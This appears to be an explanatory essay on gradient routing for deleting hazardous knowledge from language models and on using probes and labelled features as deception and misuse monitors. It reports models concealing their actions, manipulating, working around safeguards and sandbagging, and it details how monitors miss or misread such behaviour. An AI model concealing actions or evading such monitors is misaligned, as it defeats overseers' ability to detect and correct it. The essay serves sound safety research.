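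Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the method as a change to backpropagation, the procedure that works backwards from the loss L to find how each part of a network affected it. If the output of part v feeds into several parts u, the masked gradient at v is

G(v) = sum over u of α × G(u) × ∂u/∂v

where α depends on the training example and on the connection from v to u. Setting every α to 1 gives ordinary training, and setting one to 0 stops the example from changing anything through that connection. The mask has no effect on the prediction itself, to which the whole network still contributes.

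A simpler variant masks each parameter θ directly:

new θ = θ − η × m × ∂L/∂θ

Here η is the learning rate and m is 1 if the example may change θ and 0 if not. Suppose a general block and a biology block each have one weight for general text and one for biology text, all starting at 0. The prediction for a text is the sum of the two blocks' weights for that kind of text, and the correct answer is always 1. With a loss of half the squared error and η = 0.5, each weight that is used in the prediction and that the example may change rises by half the error.

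| Training example | Error | General block afterwards (general, biology) | Biology block afterwards (general, biology) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, labelled | 1 | 0.5, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Biology, labelled | 1 | 0.5, 0 | 0, 0.5 |
| Biology, labelled | 0.5 | 0.5, 0 | 0, 0.75 |
| Biology, unlabelled | 0.25 | 0.5, 0.125 | 0, 0.875 |

An unlabelled example is allowed to change both blocks, but by the last row there is little left to learn, so the general block gains only 0.125. Deleting the biology block then removes most of the biology and none of the general ability. If the unlabelled example had come first, each block would have gained 0.5, and deletion would have removed only half the biology.

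### What deletion tests

People may assume that a region labelled "biology" holds all of the model's knowledge of biology and nothing else. Deleting the region tests whether it holds all of that knowledge. If the model can still answer biology questions correctly afterwards, some of the knowledge was elsewhere. The test also requires a measurement before deletion, because a model that never learned biology would fail afterwards too.

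Deleting the region is a poor test of whether it contains only biology. If the model gets worse at chemistry, the region was contributing to chemistry. If its chemistry performance holds up, the region may still contain chemistry knowledge that is also stored elsewhere. Some versions of the method can make this duplication likely because they process general text with the region switched off, which trains the other parameters to work without it. Finding out what else the region contains requires examining it directly.

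Cloud and colleagues did this with a network that compresses a picture of a handwritten digit into 32 numbers and redraws it from them. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to the first 16 numbers and 5 to 9 to the last 16, then trained an extra decoder to redraw every digit from the last 16 alone. Its average pixel error was 0.08 on the digits 5 to 9 and 0.32 on 0 to 4, and it drew nearly the same picture for every digit from 0 to 4. The last 16 numbers therefore contained very little information about those digits.

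Routing alone didn't achieve this. In a version with a separate main decoder for each group, the two errors were 0.07 and 0.33 when training also penalised large and correlated encodings, but 0.08 and 0.09 without the penalties. A decoder could also redraw all ten digits equally well from the encodings of an ordinary network trained only on 5 to 9, with neither routing nor penalties. Presumably the strokes in a 7 or a 9 also serve for a 1 or a 4. As with the maths expert that could program, training the component on a restricted set of data did not limit it to representing that data.

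### Diamonds and ghosts

Cloud and colleagues also used routing to separate two behaviours. An agent in a grid of 25 squares was supposed to reach a diamond and avoid a ghost. The training process could check which one the agent had reached only if the episode ended on a monitored square, and the agent could see which squares were monitored. The network had a diamond expert and a ghost expert. When the training process could check, only the matching expert learned from the episode. In all other episodes, training proceeded as usual.

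After training, the researchers used the diamond expert alone. With 5% monitoring, it did about as well as the alternatives did with six times as much monitoring. An agent trained only on rewards learned to avoid monitored ghosts and to seek out nearby unmonitored ones.

This is good evidence that the ghost-seeking behaviour was mostly outside the diamond expert, including in situations nobody had labelled. But the environment is tiny, and switching off half of a more complex agent might leave behaviour that makes no sense.

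### Unlabelled data in the reserved region

In the grid, the ghost expert must have learned behaviour from unmonitored episodes. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption and suggest that labelled examples create features in the region that are useful for a wider range of data. On their account, those features then help the model predict related unlabelled examples, which reduces the error, so the other parameters are less likely to learn the same thing. The last row of the worked example shows this on a small scale.

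Absorption matters because labels are rarely complete. A developer who filters out labelled text still trains the whole model on whatever the labelling missed. Catching nearly all the target text means discarding a lot of data. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a classifier that finds 98% of hazardous biology text but removes over 8% of the training data.

The first test in a language model used a 28-million-parameter network trained on children's stories, with trees and forests as the unwanted topic. When some of the tree stories were unlabelled, routing followed by deletion removed more of the topic than filtering did, although the model also got worse at other stories. In the same test, a comparison with an earlier design called DEMix supports the proposed explanation. In DEMix, unlabelled stories never pass through the module reserved for the topic, so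 its features can't help with them. Deleting that module removed the topic only when every tree story was labelled.

Shilov and colleagues measured the effect more precisely with selective gradient masking, an improved version of the method. Labelled text on the topic changes only the reserved parameters, which are set to zero when the model trains on text labelled as unrelated. Unlabelled text can change any parameter. The researchers trained a 64-million-parameter model on stories in English and Spanish, then tried to delete the Spanish. When 20% of the Spanish, or 144 million tokens, was unlabelled, the resulting model performed as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. This share stayed at or below 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and it fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

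Even with no mask, Spanish text produced much larger gradients in the reserved parameters than in the others, relative to the size of the parameters. That fits the explanation, but this model's training labels were perfect, so the result shows how the reserved parameters respond after training, not how they come to specialise when labels are missing. Spanish is also an easy topic to isolate, because many of its tokens never occur in English.

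Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on harder topics in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They gave a language model small extra modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. They scored each result by the fraction of an ordinary model's training that would produce the same loss. In a 400-million-parameter model with half the labels missing, deleting the modules left the four topics at 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering the training data. General text scored 0.96 with deletion and 0.99 with filtering. Roland and colleagues attribute the difference on the four topics to absorption but haven't tested that directly.

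Absorption also makes labels less accurate, because the process that gathers unlabelled biology into a biology region can gather other things too. In a 303-million-parameter model, Cloud and colleagues routed the single word "California" to one number in the activations. Afterwards, the words most closely aligned with that number included "Oregon", "Colorado", "Texas" and "Florida", and "Japan" and "almonds" appeared further down the list. They present this as a success because a very narrow label had captured a broader concept, but someone who relied on the name "California" would be wrong about much of what the number represents.

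### Deleting biology from a model of Wikipedia

Shilov and colleagues then trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia, reserving one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units in each layer for biology. They compared it with two filters, one that removed biology articles and one that also removed medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table shows how much less training an ordinary model would need to perform as well, so 99% means the ordinary model would need only 1% of its training. The last column shows how much biology text each model needed to relearn the subject.

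| Method | Biology | Related subjects | Other subjects | Tokens to relearn biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking, then deletion | 99% | 38% | 5% | 92 million |
| Narrow filter | 95% | 7% | −10% | 85 million |
| Broad filter | 96% | 67% | −15% | 92 million |
| RMU | – | – | – | 13 million |

The filters have negative values because they replaced the missing articles with more text on other subjects. Models relearned biology about seven times faster after RMU, which scrambles a finished model's activations on an unwanted topic, than after masking and deletion. This suggests that RMU had mostly hidden the knowledge. When the researchers matched the models for general ability, the masked model relearned biology about as fast as the one with the narrow filter, but its loss fell faster at first, so some of its biology was apparently easier to recover.

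The penalty was already 85% before deletion, so the model had learned little biology. The 99% figure therefore doesn't show that the region had contained the model's biology knowledge. A version with weaker masking and a larger region is more informative. Its penalty rose from 30% to 88%, so it had learned a fair amount of biology and deletion removed most of it.

Deletion can also damage a model in ways unrelated to the topic. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words such as "virus" and "genome" to a reserved region in a 700-million-parameter model. Deleting the region raised the loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web pages. After brief retraining on web pages and then on two biology documents, the increases were only 0.18 on biology text and 0.03 on web pages, so most of the initial damage was unrelated to where the model stored biology. The effect on biology text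 was almost as large when they left the 20 words out of the measurement, so the region had affected more than those words.

### Larger models in 2026

Roland and colleagues trained models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters. At every size, deleting modules reduced performance on the removed topics about as much as filtering the training data did. Performance on those topics fell further behind that of an ordinary model as size increased. Fine-tuning on a small sample of the removed topic had similar effects after deletion and after filtering. In a 26-million-parameter model of children's stories, it raised the score on removed topics from 0.77 to 0.86 after deletion and from 0.78 to 0.87 after filtering. After a conventional unlearning method, the score rose from 0.84 to 0.98.

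Isolating topics in their own modules lowered the story model's scores on those topics, even with the modules in place. Topics scored 0.88 with their module and 0.69 without it when their text never changed the general parameters, compared with 1.04 and 0.89 when it always did.

These experiments also show that a module can contain more than its label suggests. To make the modules compatible with general text, the researchers switch on a random module for some general examples and let it learn from them. With all the modules deleted, general ability scored 0.98 if they had never done this and 0.79 if they had done it for every general example. The modules had evidently taken over some general work, and deletion revealed it here because the other parameters had never been trained on general text without a module switched on.

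These models were trained with masks from the start. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) instead tried to move knowledge already spread through trained mixture-of-experts models. They added eight new experts to each layer, copied from the experts to which hazardous text was routed unusually often, and updated only the new experts when training on hazardous text. After deleting the new experts, they used RMU to remove the hazardous knowledge that remained. The table gives scores for Qwen3.5, a 35-billion-parameter model, on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, where guessing scores 25%. The fine-tuning used 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions without life-science material.

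| Version | Score | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| New experts deleted | 62.9% | – |
| RMU only | 41.6% | 78.8% |
| New experts deleted, then RMU | 32.4% | 63.0% |
| The same, with the new experts put back | 80.8% | 81.7% |

Deletion alone left about two thirds of the original margin above chance, so much of the hazardous biology was still outside the experts reserved for it. But some of it was inside them. In Intern-S2, another of the models, deleting the new experts lowered the score from 79.4% to 64.3%, while deleting the same number of random experts lowered it only to 78.9%.

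Jin and colleagues argue that the knowledge must be stored in the new experts, because restoring them raises the score from 32.4% to 80.8%. This increase probably overstates how much knowledge the new experts hold. They handle most of the hazardous text, so restoring them may also let the model bypass the parts that RMU scrambled and use knowledge stored elsewhere. The drop in score from deletion alone is less ambiguous evidence.

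The label "hazardous biology" is also too narrow for the deleted experts. On ten ordinary biology and health subjects, Intern-S2 scored 85.8% after RMU alone but 68.2% when the researchers had also moved and deleted the experts. Scores on other subjects differed by only one point.

The paper's headline result for Qwen3.5 is that its score rises only to 42.8% after fine-tuning. This figure comes from putting the new experts back, fine-tuning the whole model and then deleting them again. A developer preparing a release could realistically do this, but someone who downloads the released model doesn't have those experts. The relevant figure for them is 63.0%, reached without any biology in the fine-tuning data.

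## What people overseeing AI systems can infer from a label

People who oversee AI systems use labelled components to raise alarms, correct mistakes, and explain or certify what a model does. They can also delete a component, such as a biology region, before releasing a model. These uses depend on different properties, and a component can have one property without the others.

| Use | Example | What it requires |
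|---|---|---|
| Alarm | A probe flags answers that may be deceptive | Accurate output on the cases that occur in use |
| Correction | A radiologist changes the "bone spur" score | Changing the component changes only the named thing |
| Removal | A developer deletes the biology region | The ability sits in that component and nowhere else |
| Explanation or certificate | An auditor states that a model did not try to deceive anyone | The component computes the concept, even on inputs nobody has tested |

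A probe used as an alarm has the weakest requirement to meet. The probes that Hollinsworth and colleagues tested on sabotage by AI agents may have partly detected the agents' secret instructions. That would hardly matter to a company that worries only about agents with planted instructions, because the probe would still flag the right runs. But the same probe couldn't certify that an agent isn't sabotaging its work, because an agent might commit sabotage without any secret instruction, and the tests don't show what the probe would output in that case.

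A component can also be good enough for correction without explaining much. The hybrid bird model with "benign" leakage, for example, responded well to corrections even though unnamed units supplied much of its accuracy. Removal depends on whether the rest of the model can still do the task, not on whether the component's output matches the label. If a model had also learned to program from maths text, it could probably still program after someone deleted its code expert.

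### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a model gives 1,000,000 responses and 100 of them are deceptive. A probe catches 95% of the deceptive responses and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. It raises 95 true alarms and 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999 false ones. Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are right, or 0.94%. In general,

share of alarms that are right = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

where p is the fraction of responses that are deceptive, t is the detection rate and f is the false-positive rate. When p is tiny, the result depends mostly on how f compares with p.

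| Deceptive responses per million | Detection rate | False-positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 10,000 | 95% | 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 100 | 95% | 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| 100 | 40% | 2% | 40 | 19,998 | 0.2% |

The last row uses the median detection rate from the tests on models trained to hide a goal. That rate is probably closer to what a developer would get on unfamiliar lies.

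A rate of 100 in a million is realistic for some kinds of misbehaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the developer's report on tests and risks published with the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, states that internal monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safeguards in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it checked. The true rate could be higher, since the monitoring may have missed some cases.

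A developer who automatically blocked every response flagged by the probe in the first row would block about 105 honest responses for each deceptive one. The probe is much more useful for choosing which responses to review. On average, a reviewer would have to read 10,000 randomly chosen responses to find a deceptive one, but only 106 flagged responses.

A second check can improve this. Suppose a language model rereads each flagged response and upholds 90% of the true alarms and 2% of the false ones. About 86 true alarms and 200 false ones remain, so about 30% of the remaining alarms are right, and a person can read all 286. This assumes that the two checks make different mistakes. If the probe flags role-play and the language model also mistakes role-play for deception, many false alarms will survive. If the language model upheld half of them, about 5,000 would remain and fewer than 2% of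 the remaining alarms would be right.

People who review only the flagged responses can't find the five deceptive ones that the probe missed, or even tell that it missed any. A random sample of 10,000 unflagged responses would have about a 1 in 20 chance of including one of them. To measure how often the probe misses deception, developers need to plant responses they know are deceptive, and the measured rate depends on how closely those resemble the real ones.

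### Probes in Gemini

Developers already use probes as alarms. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that informed the probes now running in public versions of Gemini. The probes read the model's activations on a user's prompt and flag requests for help with cyberattacks. They add almost no computation, since Gemini computes the activations anyway. The table compares the probe design the researchers selected with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model they instructed to classify the same prompts.

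| Prompts | Flagged by the probe | Flagged by Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short coding requests | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary coding requests in very long prompts | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Legitimate short questions about security | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attack requests | 91.4% | 91.4% |

The legitimate questions superficially resemble attacks. One asks how hackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017. The probe flagged such questions nearly ten times as often as ordinary coding requests, so it probably responds partly to the subject of security. But it let 93% of these questions through, which a probe that detected only the subject wouldn't do.

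Kramár and colleagues accounted for the rarity of attacks when they set the threshold. They minimised a weighted total error in which the false-positive rate on ordinary prompts counted ten times as much as the rate of missed attacks, and 25 times as much as the false-positive rate on legitimate security questions. Even so, if 100 of every million prompts were attacks and the rest were ordinary coding requests, the figures in the table imply that only 1.3% of the prompts the probe flagged would be attacks.

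They therefore also tested the probe together with a language model. The probe classifies a prompt alone when its score is very high or very low, and the language model classifies the rest. The language model can therefore catch some attacks that the probe alone would miss, which it could not do if it only reread the probe's alarms. Sending 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either method alone and cost about one fiftieth as much as using Flash on every prompt. The error bars are wide, so the gain in accuracy is less certain than the saving.

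The researchers call probes "a cost-effective misuse mitigation" but "fragile to distribution shifts", meaning changes in the kind of input. One design they rejected wrongly flagged 1.1% of ordinary short prompts and 82% of ordinary long ones. They also say their methods do little against people who adapt their attacks to the detector. These claims are about error rates on described sets of prompts, which is the information an alarm requires, and they don't depend on whether the probe computes "malicious intent".

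Other developers combine detectors in a similar way. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes adding "activation classifiers to detect cyberabuse" with GPT-5.6. OpenAI also trains the model to refuse, runs other safety classifiers and later investigates accounts. Anthropic accepts some false alarms in exchange for safety. Its classifiers for Fable 5.1, which may differ in design from a probe, will "continue to block some benign or borderline uses". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the safety margin is temporarily wider while engineers reduce the false-positive rate.

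### From an active feature to "the model was aware"

System cards also use labelled components to interpret what a model did, and these claims are harder to support. For Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026, researchers used sparse autoencoder features labelled with terms such as "deception" and "reward hacking" (getting a high score in an unintended way). According to *Section 4b*, part of an outside summary of the card, an automated system periodically sampled transcripts from the model's later training and checked these features. *White-Box Interpretability*, from the same summary, adds that the system flagged transcripts whose activations reached the 99th percentile.

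This works as an alarm, and apparently a useful one, since it led the researchers to episodes of manipulation and rule-breaking. But a percentile threshold will flag something even if no transcript contains deception, so a flag is only a reason to read the transcript.

The summary goes further in *Section 4a*, on episodes in which the model hid what it had done. Features associated with concealment and avoiding suspicion were active, and according to the summary, this confirms that "the model was aware its actions were deceptive". Anthropic itself is a little more careful about a later model, Claude Mythos 5, writing that its interpretability analyses "indicate that it is aware that these actions are transgressive".

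Both statements use a label as an explanation. They may well be true, but an active "concealment" feature isn't enough to establish them. A transcript in which a model hides what it did contains many words about hiding things, and the feature might respond to that subject. Having the model make the same edits with the user's open permission would be a good test. If the feature stayed just as active, it would be a poor measure of whether the model knew it was doing wrong.

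The researchers had other evidence. Steering the model with directions labelled as positive emotion increased destructive actions, and steering with directions labelled as negative emotion reduced them. This shows that the directions affect behaviour, but it doesn't establish what the "concealment" feature represents. The researchers also trained an earlier version of the model to describe activations in words. *White-Box Interpretability* warns that this tool "may confabulate", but reports that the researchers trusted concepts it mentioned consistently across a text. Consistency helps to rule out random errors, but not systematic ones such as describing every scene about secrecy as deception.

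The November 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 includes a measure of evaluation awareness that depends on readings of this kind. As cheema (2026) explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each test transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10 for whether the model internally treated the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more means "the readouts connect the state to a concrete choice or action". Mythos 5.2 reached this level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1.

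If Anthropic scored both models the same way, the rise is informative, but the level itself depends on the judge and the cut-off. Gupta and colleagues, who ran the stress tests of deception probes, had different AI judges rate the same answers for misaligned behaviour. The share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on the judge and on whether a score exactly at the cut-off counted. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* adds that an earlier Claude model's evaluators came largely from the same model family, so they may agree because they share assumptions.

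The main objection in cheema's post is that the card gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, awareness of being tested changed the model's behaviour. The criticism is fair, because the definition already implies that awareness shaped a choice. Researchers could estimate the effect by suppressing the relevant activations, repeating the tests, and comparing the change in behaviour with the change caused by suppressing an equally large random part of the activations.

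A more modest use of such readings is to judge how reliable an assessment is, and the card for Mythos 5.1 presents them under the heading "Reliability of this alignment assessment". If they suggest that a model recognised a test, assessors have a reason to put less trust in its good behaviour there, even if the detector is imperfect. The absence of such a reading is much weaker evidence that the model did not recognise the test.

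### The evidence a label should come with

Anyone who relies on a label needs test results from data that separate the concept from what usually appears with it. For the Gemini probes, the legitimate security questions provided such data because they share the subject of harmful questions but not their purpose. For a probe of deceptive intent, Gupta and colleagues recommend using outputs that are false but not deceptive, such as sarcasm and statements a model makes up by mistake.

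Results from a selected set of components also need to be compared with results from another set of the same size. Yoo and Skapars selected 19 components of a deception probe's input by their descriptions and compared them with the 19 components along which the activations varied most. The components selected by description did far better on reports about insider trading and on sandbagging. On a third set of examples, also about insider trading, the two sets did about equally well, so a high score there was no evidence that the descriptions had helped. When researchers disable parts of a model, they can make a similar comparison by disabling random parts, as in the Command A+ study. Yoo and Skapars acknowledge that they haven't yet disabled their components to check what these contribute.

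Training experiments need a similar baseline. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on unpopular but harmless opinions about aesthetics, and an AI judge still rated 5.88% of the model's coherent answers as misaligned. A researcher who found a 6% misalignment rate after training a model on harmful text could attribute it to the harm in the text, when any unusual text might have had the same effect.

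One metric is rarely enough to judge a detector. In the Gemini table, which detector looks better depends on whether the developer cares more about ordinary requests or legitimate security questions. A probe can also have a high AUC but a poor detection rate at a strict threshold, as the falsification probe did. A developer who plans to use a probe as an alarm should publish its detection rate at the threshold in use and its false-positive rate for each kind of traffic.

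Finally, a label needs retesting whenever the model changes. A probe's weights fit the activations of one version of a model, and further training can move the information elsewhere. Even storing Command A+ at a different numerical precision changed the conclusion about its Spanish experts. The evidence also applies only to the particular probe tested. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe design from 100 random starting points and found that probes with the same design, training data and label could differ substantially in performance.

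### Is this too much to ask?

Gupta and colleagues argue that the evidence required should depend on the decision. Showing that a model does something at a certain rate in a described test can justify monitoring or public disclosure. Restricting a model's use calls for evidence that the behaviour has harmful effects in realistic settings. Evidence about internal causes, from interventions and tests of other explanations, is appropriate for a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. On this view, overseers can use a label that nobody has fully verified to raise an alarm, but not to certify that a system is safe.

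Their case for strict standards is partly practical. If researchers present weak evidence as strong, developers may spend limited effort on the wrong problems and neglect real ones, and repeated overclaiming makes later warnings less credible. False reassurance seems at least as serious. A developer who believes that a "deception" probe detects all deception may drop other checks that would have caught what the probe misses.

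The opposing argument is that waiting for good evidence can be dangerous. Industries used calls for more research to delay regulation of tobacco, ozone-depleting chemicals and fossil fuels long after the harm was apparent. If missing a deceptive model does far more harm than investigating an honest one, it makes sense to act on a doubtful alarm. Gupta and colleagues largely accept acting on such alarms and object only to describing uncertain evidence as settled.

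Imperfect detectors can also add safety when developers combine them with other checks. Suppose a monitor that reads a model's visible output misses 20 of 100 deceptive responses, and a probe catches only 40% of such responses. If their misses are independent, the probe catches 8 of the 20, and the number missed falls to 12. The probe only has to catch responses that the monitor misses to provide this benefit, whether or not it computes "deception". If the monitor already catches all 40 responses that the probe catches, the number missed stays at 20 and the probe adds only false alarms. The detection rates are the same in both cases, so developers who rely on several checks should also report how much the checks' misses overlap.
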